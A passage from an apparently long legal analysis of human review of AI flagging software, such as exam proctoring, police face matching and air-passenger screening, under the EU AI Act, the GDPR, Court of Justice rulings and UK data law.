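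Baum and Laux's categories also depend on where one process ends and the next begins. If the process is deciding whom to report, the reviewer takes part in it, because a flag must pass review before anyone is reported. If the process is flagging, the software completes it alone, and a reviewer who rejects a flag is correcting the output from outside. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both take part in a process and oversee it, and that sometimes nobody else is available, but they warn that taking part makes it harder to keep a critical distance.

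Someone who reviews flags can be an overseer, but reviewing flags is not enough to make them one. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight, and Gaube and colleagues likewise insist that oversight is deliberate. A university that forwards flags to whoever happens to teach the course has not clearly assigned anyone to oversee the system, even if that person reviews every flag.

### Noticing malfunctions from the queue

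Reviewers notice some faults. If a barking dog sets off the software in every second clip, a lecturer will soon know. But if an update halves the share of cheats the software catches, the lecturer can't tell from the queue, because the missed cheats don't appear in it.

Individual lecturers also see too few flags to recognise a change in the error rate. If an update doubled the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, a lecturer with 30 honest students would expect false flags to rise from 1.5 to three. Even without the update, the lecturer would see three or more almost one time in five. An exam office that counted false flags across 9,800 honest sessions would see them rise from about 490 to 980.

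One reply is that the duty can be shared. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Baum and Laux recommend several layers of oversight, as do Gaube and colleagues. Someone close to the work corrects single outputs, someone else looks for patterns across many cases, and a third person checks that the organisation is following the law. The lecturer then doesn't have to monitor the whole system, provided the exam office does. This arrangement is sensible, but the objection still holds, because the exam office's figures and audits, not the lecturer's review, would satisfy the monitoring requirement.

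A university could also reply that missed cheating doesn't matter here, because Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a student who gets away with using a hidden phone hardly threatens any of them. That seems right, and it may excuse a small college from watching hundreds of hours of unflagged video. But the college still has to look beyond the queue to check for discrimination, which is a matter of fundamental rights. If the software loses track of dark-skinned faces more often than pale ones, the queue contains only the students it flagged, and nobody can compare how often each group is flagged without also counting the students it didn't flag.

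### Being aware of automation bias

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025), Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained the wording. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on automation bias, but the final Act explains little about what overseers and providers should do about it.

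The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on providers alone. Providers control the screen and the manual, but the bias also depends on tiredness, workload and training, which depend largely on the deployer. Awareness may not help much either. A lighter workload can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, while a warning in the manual might raise awareness without reducing the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will print the warning and consider the duty met.

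They offer two ways to read the law more strictly. The first starts from Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training and support. Because Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias, they argue that the training should cover it. This reading is plausible, as they say, but not certain, because Article 26 never mentions the bias. The second relies on the word "effectively" in Article 14. They argue that a provider that never checks whether its warnings work can't claim that its system allows effective oversight.

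The second reading goes further than the text requires, because Article 14 obliges providers to *enable* people to remain aware. It would be reasonable to hold each party responsible for the causes it controls. A provider controls whether the screen shows a red "High" rating before the clip begins, but it has little control over whether a lecturer reviews flags at midnight after a day of teaching.

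It is still uncertain how much reviewers' awareness of automation bias helps. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper treats this as Article 14 failing in exactly the way its drafters foresaw, but the figure doesn't measure how much a warning would have reduced the bias.

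Exam reviewers, who see mostly false flags, may be more prone to dismiss too many, a tendency Article 14 does not mention. Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that the legislators deliberately treated wrongly rejecting a system's advice as less serious than wrongly following it. They add that providers could respond by designing systems that encourage too much rejection. In exam review, that would mostly spare honest students but miss some cheats, a trade-off that many universities would accept but a police force looking for a dangerous person might not.

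### Dismissing a flag and stopping the system

A lecturer who dismisses a flag disregards one output, a power listed in Article 14(4)(d). The same provision covers deciding not to use the system, and Article 14(4)(e) adds the power to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar means. A lecturer who opens the recordings the next day has neither power. The software has already recorded and scored the whole class, and the lecturer probably can't switch it off for the next exam.

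A flag can also continue to have effects after it is dismissed. A session may keep its "High" rating after the lecturer has cleared every flag in it, and someone else may have received a copy of a flag. The Kenwood High School case showed that cancelling an alert does little good if the cancellation doesn't reach everyone who has the alert.

Because Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, the university can also let lecturers dismiss flags and give the exam office the power to suspend the software, as long as a lecturer who sees something wrong can reach the office in time. Someone at the university needs that power in any case, because Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk. Stopping the software during a live exam needs some planning. In a safe state, students would presumably keep writing while a human invigilator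 takes over, so a stop that locked 150 students out of their exam would not qualify.

Authority and time are harder to settle by reorganising. A lecturer who can dismiss flags, but whose head of department wants an explanation for every dismissal, has less authority in practice than in the software. Article 26 doesn't define "necessary support", but the term presumably includes time to watch the clips, since training doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to open them.

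### What makes oversight "effective"

Article 14 seems mainly to require that effective oversight be possible. Systems must be designed so that people *can* oversee them effectively, overseers must be *enabled* to do certain things, and oversight must *aim* to reduce risks. On this reading, a reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag has made a mistake, but neither the provider nor the university has broken Article 14.

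Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is what a flagged student would care about, but it is hard to apply as a legal rule because, as Baum and Laux concede, nobody has an agreed measure of "safe enough". If a reviewer in the running example is right 90% of the time, a regulator could call the review effective because it clears most of the honest students, or ineffective because a quarter of the confirmed cases are still wrong.

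The capability to overrule a system is also easy to fake. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can see that the university appointed someone and held a training course, but not whether that person is able to overrule the system. The paper calls such procedure a poor proxy for the capability. The capability also weakens when a system works well, because the overseer gets little practice at disagreeing with it.

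The best reading probably lies between the two. Article 14 concerns oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", so reviewers must be able to exercise it under their actual working conditions. A single bad outcome wouldn't breach the article, but if reviewers could not have done better with the time and information they had, that would be evidence of a breach.

This matters most for an overloaded queue. Reviewing the 650 flags properly takes 65 hours. If the university pays for 20 hours and expects a verdict on every flag, reviewers have less than two minutes for each one, including the time to write down the verdict. The university would then have trouble showing that it gave its reviewers the necessary support. It would also be ignoring the provider's instructions if they specify six minutes per flag. The provider could also be at fault if its default settings produce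 more flags than an ordinary customer could review, because that design makes the system hard to oversee.

A long queue doesn't breach Article 14 by itself, because unopened flags are harmless if nobody acts on them. Problems arise when reviewers confirm flags without watching the footage, or when an unopened flag stays on a student's file and is later used against them. No court has ruled on these questions, because the duties don't yet apply.

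A breach would be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, because a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the time stamps. If the logs show that a reviewer confirmed a 30-second clip after nine seconds, a court can conclude without expert psychological evidence that the reviewer didn't watch it to the end.

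The totals can also be evidence of poor review. Suppose a reviewer confirms 620 of the 650 flags. Only 160 students cheated, so at least 460 of the confirmed flags must be false, even though nobody can say which. In practice, an expert would first have to estimate how many flags were correct, and the two sides would argue about the base rate. But on any plausible estimate, a reviewer who confirms 95% of the flags from software known to be wrong most of the time is not exercising much judgement.

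### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Exam proctoring doesn't normally identify anyone in this sense, so the rule doesn't apply to the lecturer.

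*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, explains that two people must verify a match because an incorrect one can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The two can work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The rule shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs.

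Each person has to compare the faces, so a force can't simply have two people click to confirm a match. The recital is about how to document the verifications, and a log entry doesn't replace the comparison it records. It is less clear whether the second person may know what the first decided. "Separately" doesn't necessarily mean "blind", and neither the article nor the recital forbids showing the second person a colleague's verdict. The purpose of the rule suggests avoiding this where possible, because a second opinion is useful only if the two people can make different mistakes.

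The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't make that decision itself. But police and border authorities are among the main users of this technology, so a handful of national laws could remove much of the rule's practical effect. The recital justifies the exception only by the "specificities" of these fields. Speed is presumably one of them, because a wanted person may be out of sight before a second officer has looked at the screen. That reason is weak for a search of stored photographs, where a second comparison would delay an investigation by only minutes.

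Under Article 26(10), police who search stored photographs for a suspect or convicted offender must also get authorisation from a court or similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They must record each use in the police file, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. A search with a CCTV still of a burglar, like the one that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest in England, would seem to fall within that exemption. If an EU country also waived the two-person rule, police there could run such a search without authorisation and with only one reviewer, though they still couldn't base an adverse legal decision solely on the output.

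### Spanish guidance and an unfinished standard

The strongest official support for flag review comes from a guide to Article 14 by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. It recommends that in high-risk uses a person should normally validate each of the system's actions, even when there are many. It is less favourable to systems that act first and leave a person to reverse the result, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. An instructor who checks every flag before reporting anyone therefore follows the agency's recommendation. Baum and Laux, however, would call that instructor a gate and would still ask who is providing oversight.

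The guide is not legally binding, and its two worked examples differ from flagging in which cases a person reviews. In one, software proposes an amount of social aid for each family that applies, and an official reviews every proposal, including those that would give a family nothing. In the other, a doctor approves each dose that an insulin pump suggests. A flag reviewer sees only the cases the software picked out. If leaving a session unflagged counts as one of the system's actions, validating every action would mean watching every exam, and the software would save no work.

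In addition to review, AESIA asks that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever role humans have in it. The system should also record what it proposed and what the person finally did, which would supply the figures needed to catch a reviewer who confirms almost everything. The agency also wants people assessed after training to make sure they have absorbed it.

Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. AESIA wants to confine it to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to an actual one. That restriction is sensible for insulin, but it weakens the test, since people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. Duolingo planted fake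 flags in its proctors' normal work. A university could do the same fairly safely if it removed the planted cases before anyone wrote a report.

A harmonised standard would carry more weight than a national guide because it gives a presumption of compliance. The European Ombudsman notes that in May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. The one on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). AESIA's guide still directs readers to Part 1 of the series for human oversight, but DIN's listing shows that Part 1 now covers only logging and that oversight has moved to Part 3.

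According to DIN's summary, the draft is meant for every sector and mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore specify what a stop function has to do but not how many hours a university must give its lecturers. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist verified by psychologists. They thought testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be best, but doubted that legislators or standards bodies would want to require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

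Article 14 leaves much open, so it matters who writes the standards. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission wasn't doing enough to make standard-setting transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. The decision changes little for students and others who are flagged, because private organisations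 will continue to draft the text that defines adequate oversight of surveillance software.

### Is review enough, enough with conditions, or a fig leaf?

The best argument that review suffices starts from Article 14(3), which requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy. Flagging software has very little autonomy. It can't fail or report a student, and every serious consequence needs a person's approval. On this argument, the human decision is already the safeguard, so the software doesn't need the heavy supervision that suits a system acting by itself. AESIA's recommendation and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also support this view.

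This is a good argument for a light duty, but not for one that any review would satisfy. Some harm occurs whatever the reviewer decides. At Otago, 87 students had their grades delayed, though only ten cases turned out to be misconduct. The argument also assumes that a reviewer who can reject a flag is able to tell when to reject it, which is what Articles 14 and 26 regulate.

A more demanding view accepts flag review if the deployer gives reviewers what they need and tests whether they succeed. Laux and Ruschemeier come close to this view, as do Gaube and colleagues, who count error detection as one form of effective oversight. It gives meaning to the words "effectively", "competence", "authority" and "support", which the first argument does not address. It also replaces an unanswerable question about what reviewers are capable of with one that a university can investigate using planted flags.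 Its weakness is that nobody has set a pass mark, so a university that finds its reviewers wrong one time in ten still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Ben Green, an American researcher, rejects human oversight requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets vendors and public bodies avoid responsibility for the harm. Gaube and colleagues favour oversight but share some of his concern. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

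Exam proctoring fits this description well. A university might never buy software that reported students itself if it was wrong about three in four of those it flagged, but the same purchase looks prudent when a lecturer reviews the flags. The vendor says that it decides nothing, the university says that a human checks everything, and the lecturer, who chose neither the software nor the number of flags, gets the blame for a false accusation.

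The Act requires risk management and accuracy separately from oversight, so a provider can't lawfully excuse a bad detector by pointing to the reviewer. But the Act doesn't set a minimum precision for exam software, and in practice providers may well use the reviewer as an excuse anyway. Green proposes that public bodies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public approves its adoption. The evidence requirement is close to what the more demanding view already requires. The main difference is that Green wants the evidence before the purchase, when a university can still decide not to buy.

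Of the three views, the view that review is enough with adequate resources and testing fits the text best. The law clearly allows people who use a system's output to oversee it, but only under certain conditions. Green's objection is better understood as a criticism of the law than as a reading of it, but it is a good reason to interpret those conditions strictly.

### A lecturer, a vendor's team and a police officer

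Suppose a lecturer receives 50 flags after an exam. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes five hours, and at the precision of the example software, about 37 of them are false. The lecturer knows the students and the exam rules and can dismiss any flag, which meets the parts of Article 14 about interpreting single flags and being able to disregard them. To meet the rest, the university would have to tell the lecturer beforehand how often the software is wrong and allow five hours for the review. Someone else would have to follow the figures across courses and be able to suspend the software. If the lecturer has only one hour, enough for ten flags, the 40 unopened flags must have no effect on anyone.

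A vendor's review team has more practice than a lecturer, and Article 26 doesn't require overseers to be the deployer's own employees, so a university can probably assign part of the oversight to that team. But the team works for the company that sells the software and can't stop the university from using it. If the vendor passes on only 5 of 50 flags, the lecturer doesn't see the other 45, and the software looks more accurate than it is. To monitor the system, the university would need the counts of all flags, including dismissed ones, and a sample of the dismissed clips. The university also remains responsible as the deployer, although a vendor that runs the whole service might count as a deployer too.

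A police camera in an EU city might match a passer-by to a watchlist, in a situation where the Act allows this. An operator in a van then compares the two faces and radios a nearby officer. The operator and the officer can be the two people Article 14(5) requires, but only if the officer also compares the passer-by's face with the watchlist picture. An officer who hears "confirmed match, grey jacket" and finds the person by the jacket has not verified the match. Both comparisons must come before the stop, because stopping someone is an action based on the match. Asking for identification during the stop is too late to count as the second comparison.

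If national law waives the two-person rule, the operator's judgement alone satisfies that paragraph, but the rest of Article 14 still applies. The force would have to keep the operator ready to reject a rare false match. One way would be to show the operator planted mismatches that are never passed to anyone outside the van.

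## Human review under data protection law and the Court of Justice

The oversight duty in Article 14 doesn't apply to most high-risk flagging systems until December 2027, and it doesn't cover many other flagging systems at all. European data protection law already covers nearly all of these systems, because a flag about an identifiable person is personal data. An EU school that scanned pupils' messages or ran a gun detector on its cameras would have to comply with data protection law today.

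### Decisions that no person really makes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about credit scores, that this is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the person never invokes it.

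The article has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Neither of those two exceptions fits exam flags well. A university that could ask a lecturer to decide will struggle to show that an automated decision is necessary, and a student who has no other way to sit the exam can hardly consent freely.

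Most universities would therefore argue that the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing because a person reviews the flag. The EU's data protection regulators anticipated this argument in joint guidelines, revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement has to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A lecturer who confirms flags without opening them clearly fails this test. A lecturer who watches the webcam clip but ignores an available screen recording may also fail, because the recording could show what the student was doing.

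Police forces come under a separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680. Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises, with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. Neither consent nor a contract can justify such a decision. If an officer arrested whoever the software named, without comparing the faces or looking for other evidence, the force would have a weak argument that a person had made the decision.

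In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Member states appear to have dropped the change in a Council draft early in 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

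On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 among the position's GDPR changes. That suggests the Council did not change it, though summaries can omit things. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiating with the Council, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

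### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Proctorio makes much the same argument about its software and the universities that use it.

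The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Software calculated the score, so the processing was solely automated. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and the German court had found that too low a score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, even though a bank then decided whether to lend.

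The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same software could therefore be making decisions for one customer and not for another. The Court did not say how much review by a bank employee would have been needed to change the result. Baum and Laux treat this as a legal question that their distinction between gates and switches can't settle.

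Suppose two universities use the same exam software. At each, the software rates 200 sessions High, and 50 of those involve cheating. The first university reports 194 of the 200 students to its examination board, and the second reports 50.

At the first university, a High rating leads to a report 97% of the time, and at least 144 of the reported students are honest. If a report significantly affects a student, the rating is probably a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, whoever signs the report. At the second university, reviewers reject three ratings in four. The rating determines which recordings they open but doesn't seem to determine what happens to the student.

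These percentages don't reliably show whether reviewers used their own judgement. The second university might have reported the 50 students with the highest scores without watching a single clip. It would still have rejected 75% of the High ratings, but the software would have chosen every student the university reported. A reviewer can also agree with nearly every flag because nearly every flag is right, as in London's live face matching. How reviewers respond when the software is wrong is better evidence of human judgement, and a university could test this by planting false flags.

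Baum and Laux add that two people in the same position can differ in whether they judge independently of the software or through it. A lecturer who sees a red "High" before the clip starts may sincerely believe the decision was their own. Courts can't directly observe whether a reviewer judged independently, so they will probably have to look at how often reviewers depart from the score, and in which cases.

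The report's effect on the student is also open to dispute. If the board hears the student and examines the evidence afresh, the university can argue that the report alone has little effect on the student. That argument is weaker if the board upholds almost every report, or if the report delays a grade the student needs for a job or another course.

The gap that worried the Court is smaller in exam proctoring. A university normally decides why and how the vendor processes the recordings, so it can't easily tell a student that only the vendor can explain the score. A court might therefore treat the rating and the report as a single decision by the university and ask whether the lecturer's part in it was meaningful. The first university would probably lose under that approach too.

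Article 22 can also apply to systems that act before anyone reviews a flag. In Lawrence, Kansas, monitoring software deleted pupils' photographs before the school had looked into the flag. If an EU school's software did this, the decision to delete would have been made without human review, even if the head teacher reviewed it carefully the next day. The school could argue that losing a few photographs isn't a significant effect. But under recital 71 of the GDPR, a decision can include a "measure", and such a measure should not concern a child.

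### Air passengers and the hits that failed review

The Court of Justice of the EU (2022) had already considered human review in much more detail when the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law on air passenger data. The law implemented the EU's PNR Directive, named after the "passenger name record" that an airline keeps for each booking.

Airlines send the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit in the country concerned. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and can also apply preset criteria meant to pick out people nobody suspected before. A member of staff must review any hit before the unit may pass the person's data to the police or another authority, which decides what to do.

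In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the software had wrongly identified at least five out of every six people it flagged. Its precision was therefore at most about 17%, compared with 25% for the exam software in the running example. The figure combines the database comparisons and the preset criteria, so it doesn't show which was less precise.

It also depends on how accurately the reviewers judged. Suppose the software identified 600 people and reviewers confirmed 100 of them. If the reviewers were right about 90% of the real hits and 90% of the false ones, only 50 of the 600 hits were real. The reviewers would have confirmed 45 of those, along with 55 innocent passengers. The 90% is an assumption, but the example shows that precision could have been half the rate calculated from the reviewers' verdicts, and that most of the people whose data reached the police could have been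 innocent.

The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that the system's many false positives, and the possibility that the software missed people, made it less suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The system was still suitable because it had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. But with so many false positives, its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. The review is therefore part of the legal justification for processing every passenger's data, and a government that let it become a formality would undermine that justification.

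The Court then set out what a proper check involves. Its requirements come from the PNR Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they don't directly bind a university that reviews exam flags. The right column of the table shows how an examination office could follow the same principles.

| Required for passenger data | Equivalent for exam flags |
|---|---|
| A person reviews each hit before the unit passes it on | Nobody reports a student on the strength of an unopened flag |
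| Staff follow clear, objective criteria, so that they treat similar hits alike | A written rule on when looking away from the screen counts as suspicious |
| Staff look for discriminatory results as well as wrong ones | A comparison of false flags across groups of students |
| The unit documents the automated processing and the review | A log of what the reviewer watched and decided |
| Authorities prefer the result of the review to the software's result | A dismissed flag has no further effect |
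| The unit has the staff and equipment it needs | Enough paid hours to review the flags |
| The person affected can understand how the criteria work and go to court | An explanation of the flag and a way to appeal |

The unit must not pass on a hit if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, so a reviewer who can't tell whether a hit is correct has to dismiss it. An instructor who followed this rule would not report the student from the first example for the unexplained key combination alone.

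The requirement of uniform criteria goes further than anything in Article 22. If one lecturer reports every student who looks away for ten seconds and another reports none, both may be making real decisions, but their inconsistency would not meet the standard for passenger data. At Kenwood High School, armed police came even though three reviewers had cancelled the alert. The passenger-data rules prefer the human result, so they would have required the police to give the cancellation more weight than the alert.

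The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. One reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The other was that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger can't challenge the result effectively. A model that stops learning once it is in use would keep its criteria fixed but could be just as hard to understand. Many of the video detectors that flag unusual behaviour are both fixed and hard to understand, and the written explanations that some of them produce don't reliably show what caused the score.

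The judgment leaves at least two matters unsettled. Another commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it doesn't specify how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. A government could still argue that good review makes a system proportionate even if 99 in 100 of its hits are wrong. The commentary also notes that people who don't know about a hit can hardly decide whether to go to court. The ruling therefore seems to require authorities to tell people when reviewers confirm a hit on them, although neither the directive nor most national laws expressly say so.

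### Harms that review did not cure

The Court upheld the directive by reading it narrowly, and several of the limits it imposed do not depend on how well people review hits. *CJEU Case C-817/19*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), summarises the ruling. A country may not process the data of passengers on all flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have reasons for its choice. It also may not use the system for border control or to combat illegal immigration.

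The Court also rejected a general rule that kept every passenger's data for five years. After the first six months, a country may keep a passenger's data only if the software, a later check or something else has produced objective evidence of a risk. Belgium had let its passenger information unit approve the release of full records after six months. The Court did not allow this, so a unit's review of its own hits can't replace an independent decision about access.

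Human review can't solve these problems because they mostly affect people the software never flagged. Correctly dismissing every false hit doesn't help a passenger whose travel history is kept in a database for five years. The Court of Justice of the EU described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, and that description would still apply if the software made no mistakes.

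The GDPR sets similar limits for organisations outside policing. The Court of Justice of the EU repeated in the SCHUFA case that all processing of personal data needs a legal basis and must follow the GDPR's general principles, which include accuracy, limiting data to what is necessary and storing it no longer than necessary. In the running example, a university with excellent reviewers would still need a good reason to keep the 9,350 unflagged recordings. Auditing a random sample for missed cheating is one reason, but the university could draw the sample soon after the exam and delete the rest.

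### Who decided, and who is in control

Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the chain that leads to a decision, and they argue that Article 14 calls for a different kind of involvement. An organisation can meet either requirement without meeting the other, because Article 22 depends on whether a person really made a particular decision, while Article 14 depends on whether people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system.

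Suppose a lecturer watches every flagged clip, asks the student for an explanation and reports only those who seem to have cheated. Nobody at the university tracks how often the software is wrong or has the power to suspend it. Article 22 doesn't prohibit these decisions, because a person made each one. But once the AI Act's duties apply, the lecturer's careful review won't be enough, because the university will also need people who monitor the system and can stop it.

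Suppose another university's software automatically withholds the grade of every student whose session it rates High. A trained team watches the error rates, can release any grade and can switch the software off within minutes. This could well be effective oversight under Article 14. But no person decided to withhold the grades, and the decision significantly affects a student who misses an admission deadline because of it. The university would breach Article 22 unless one of the exceptions applied. The team's power to release grades wouldn't prevent the breach, because the GDPR requires human intervention after the decision as a safeguard for automated decisions that are otherwise lawful.

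The second university could solve the problem by having someone look at each session before it withholds the grade. Reviewing 200 sessions at six minutes each would take 20 hours. The first university needs a different remedy, because allowing the lecturer more time would not give anyone an overview of the software's errors.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Much of the evidence on police reviewers comes from Britain, which now has its own version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The Act loosened the general prohibition for ordinary personal data but kept stricter rules for sensitive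 data, including the biometric data that police use to identify people. An officer who compares the two faces and lets a wrongly flagged person walk past is clearly involved in the decision, while an investigator who takes a match as proof is less clearly involved. Even a meaningfully involved reviewer can be wrong, as the Australian passport staff often were when they compared similar faces.
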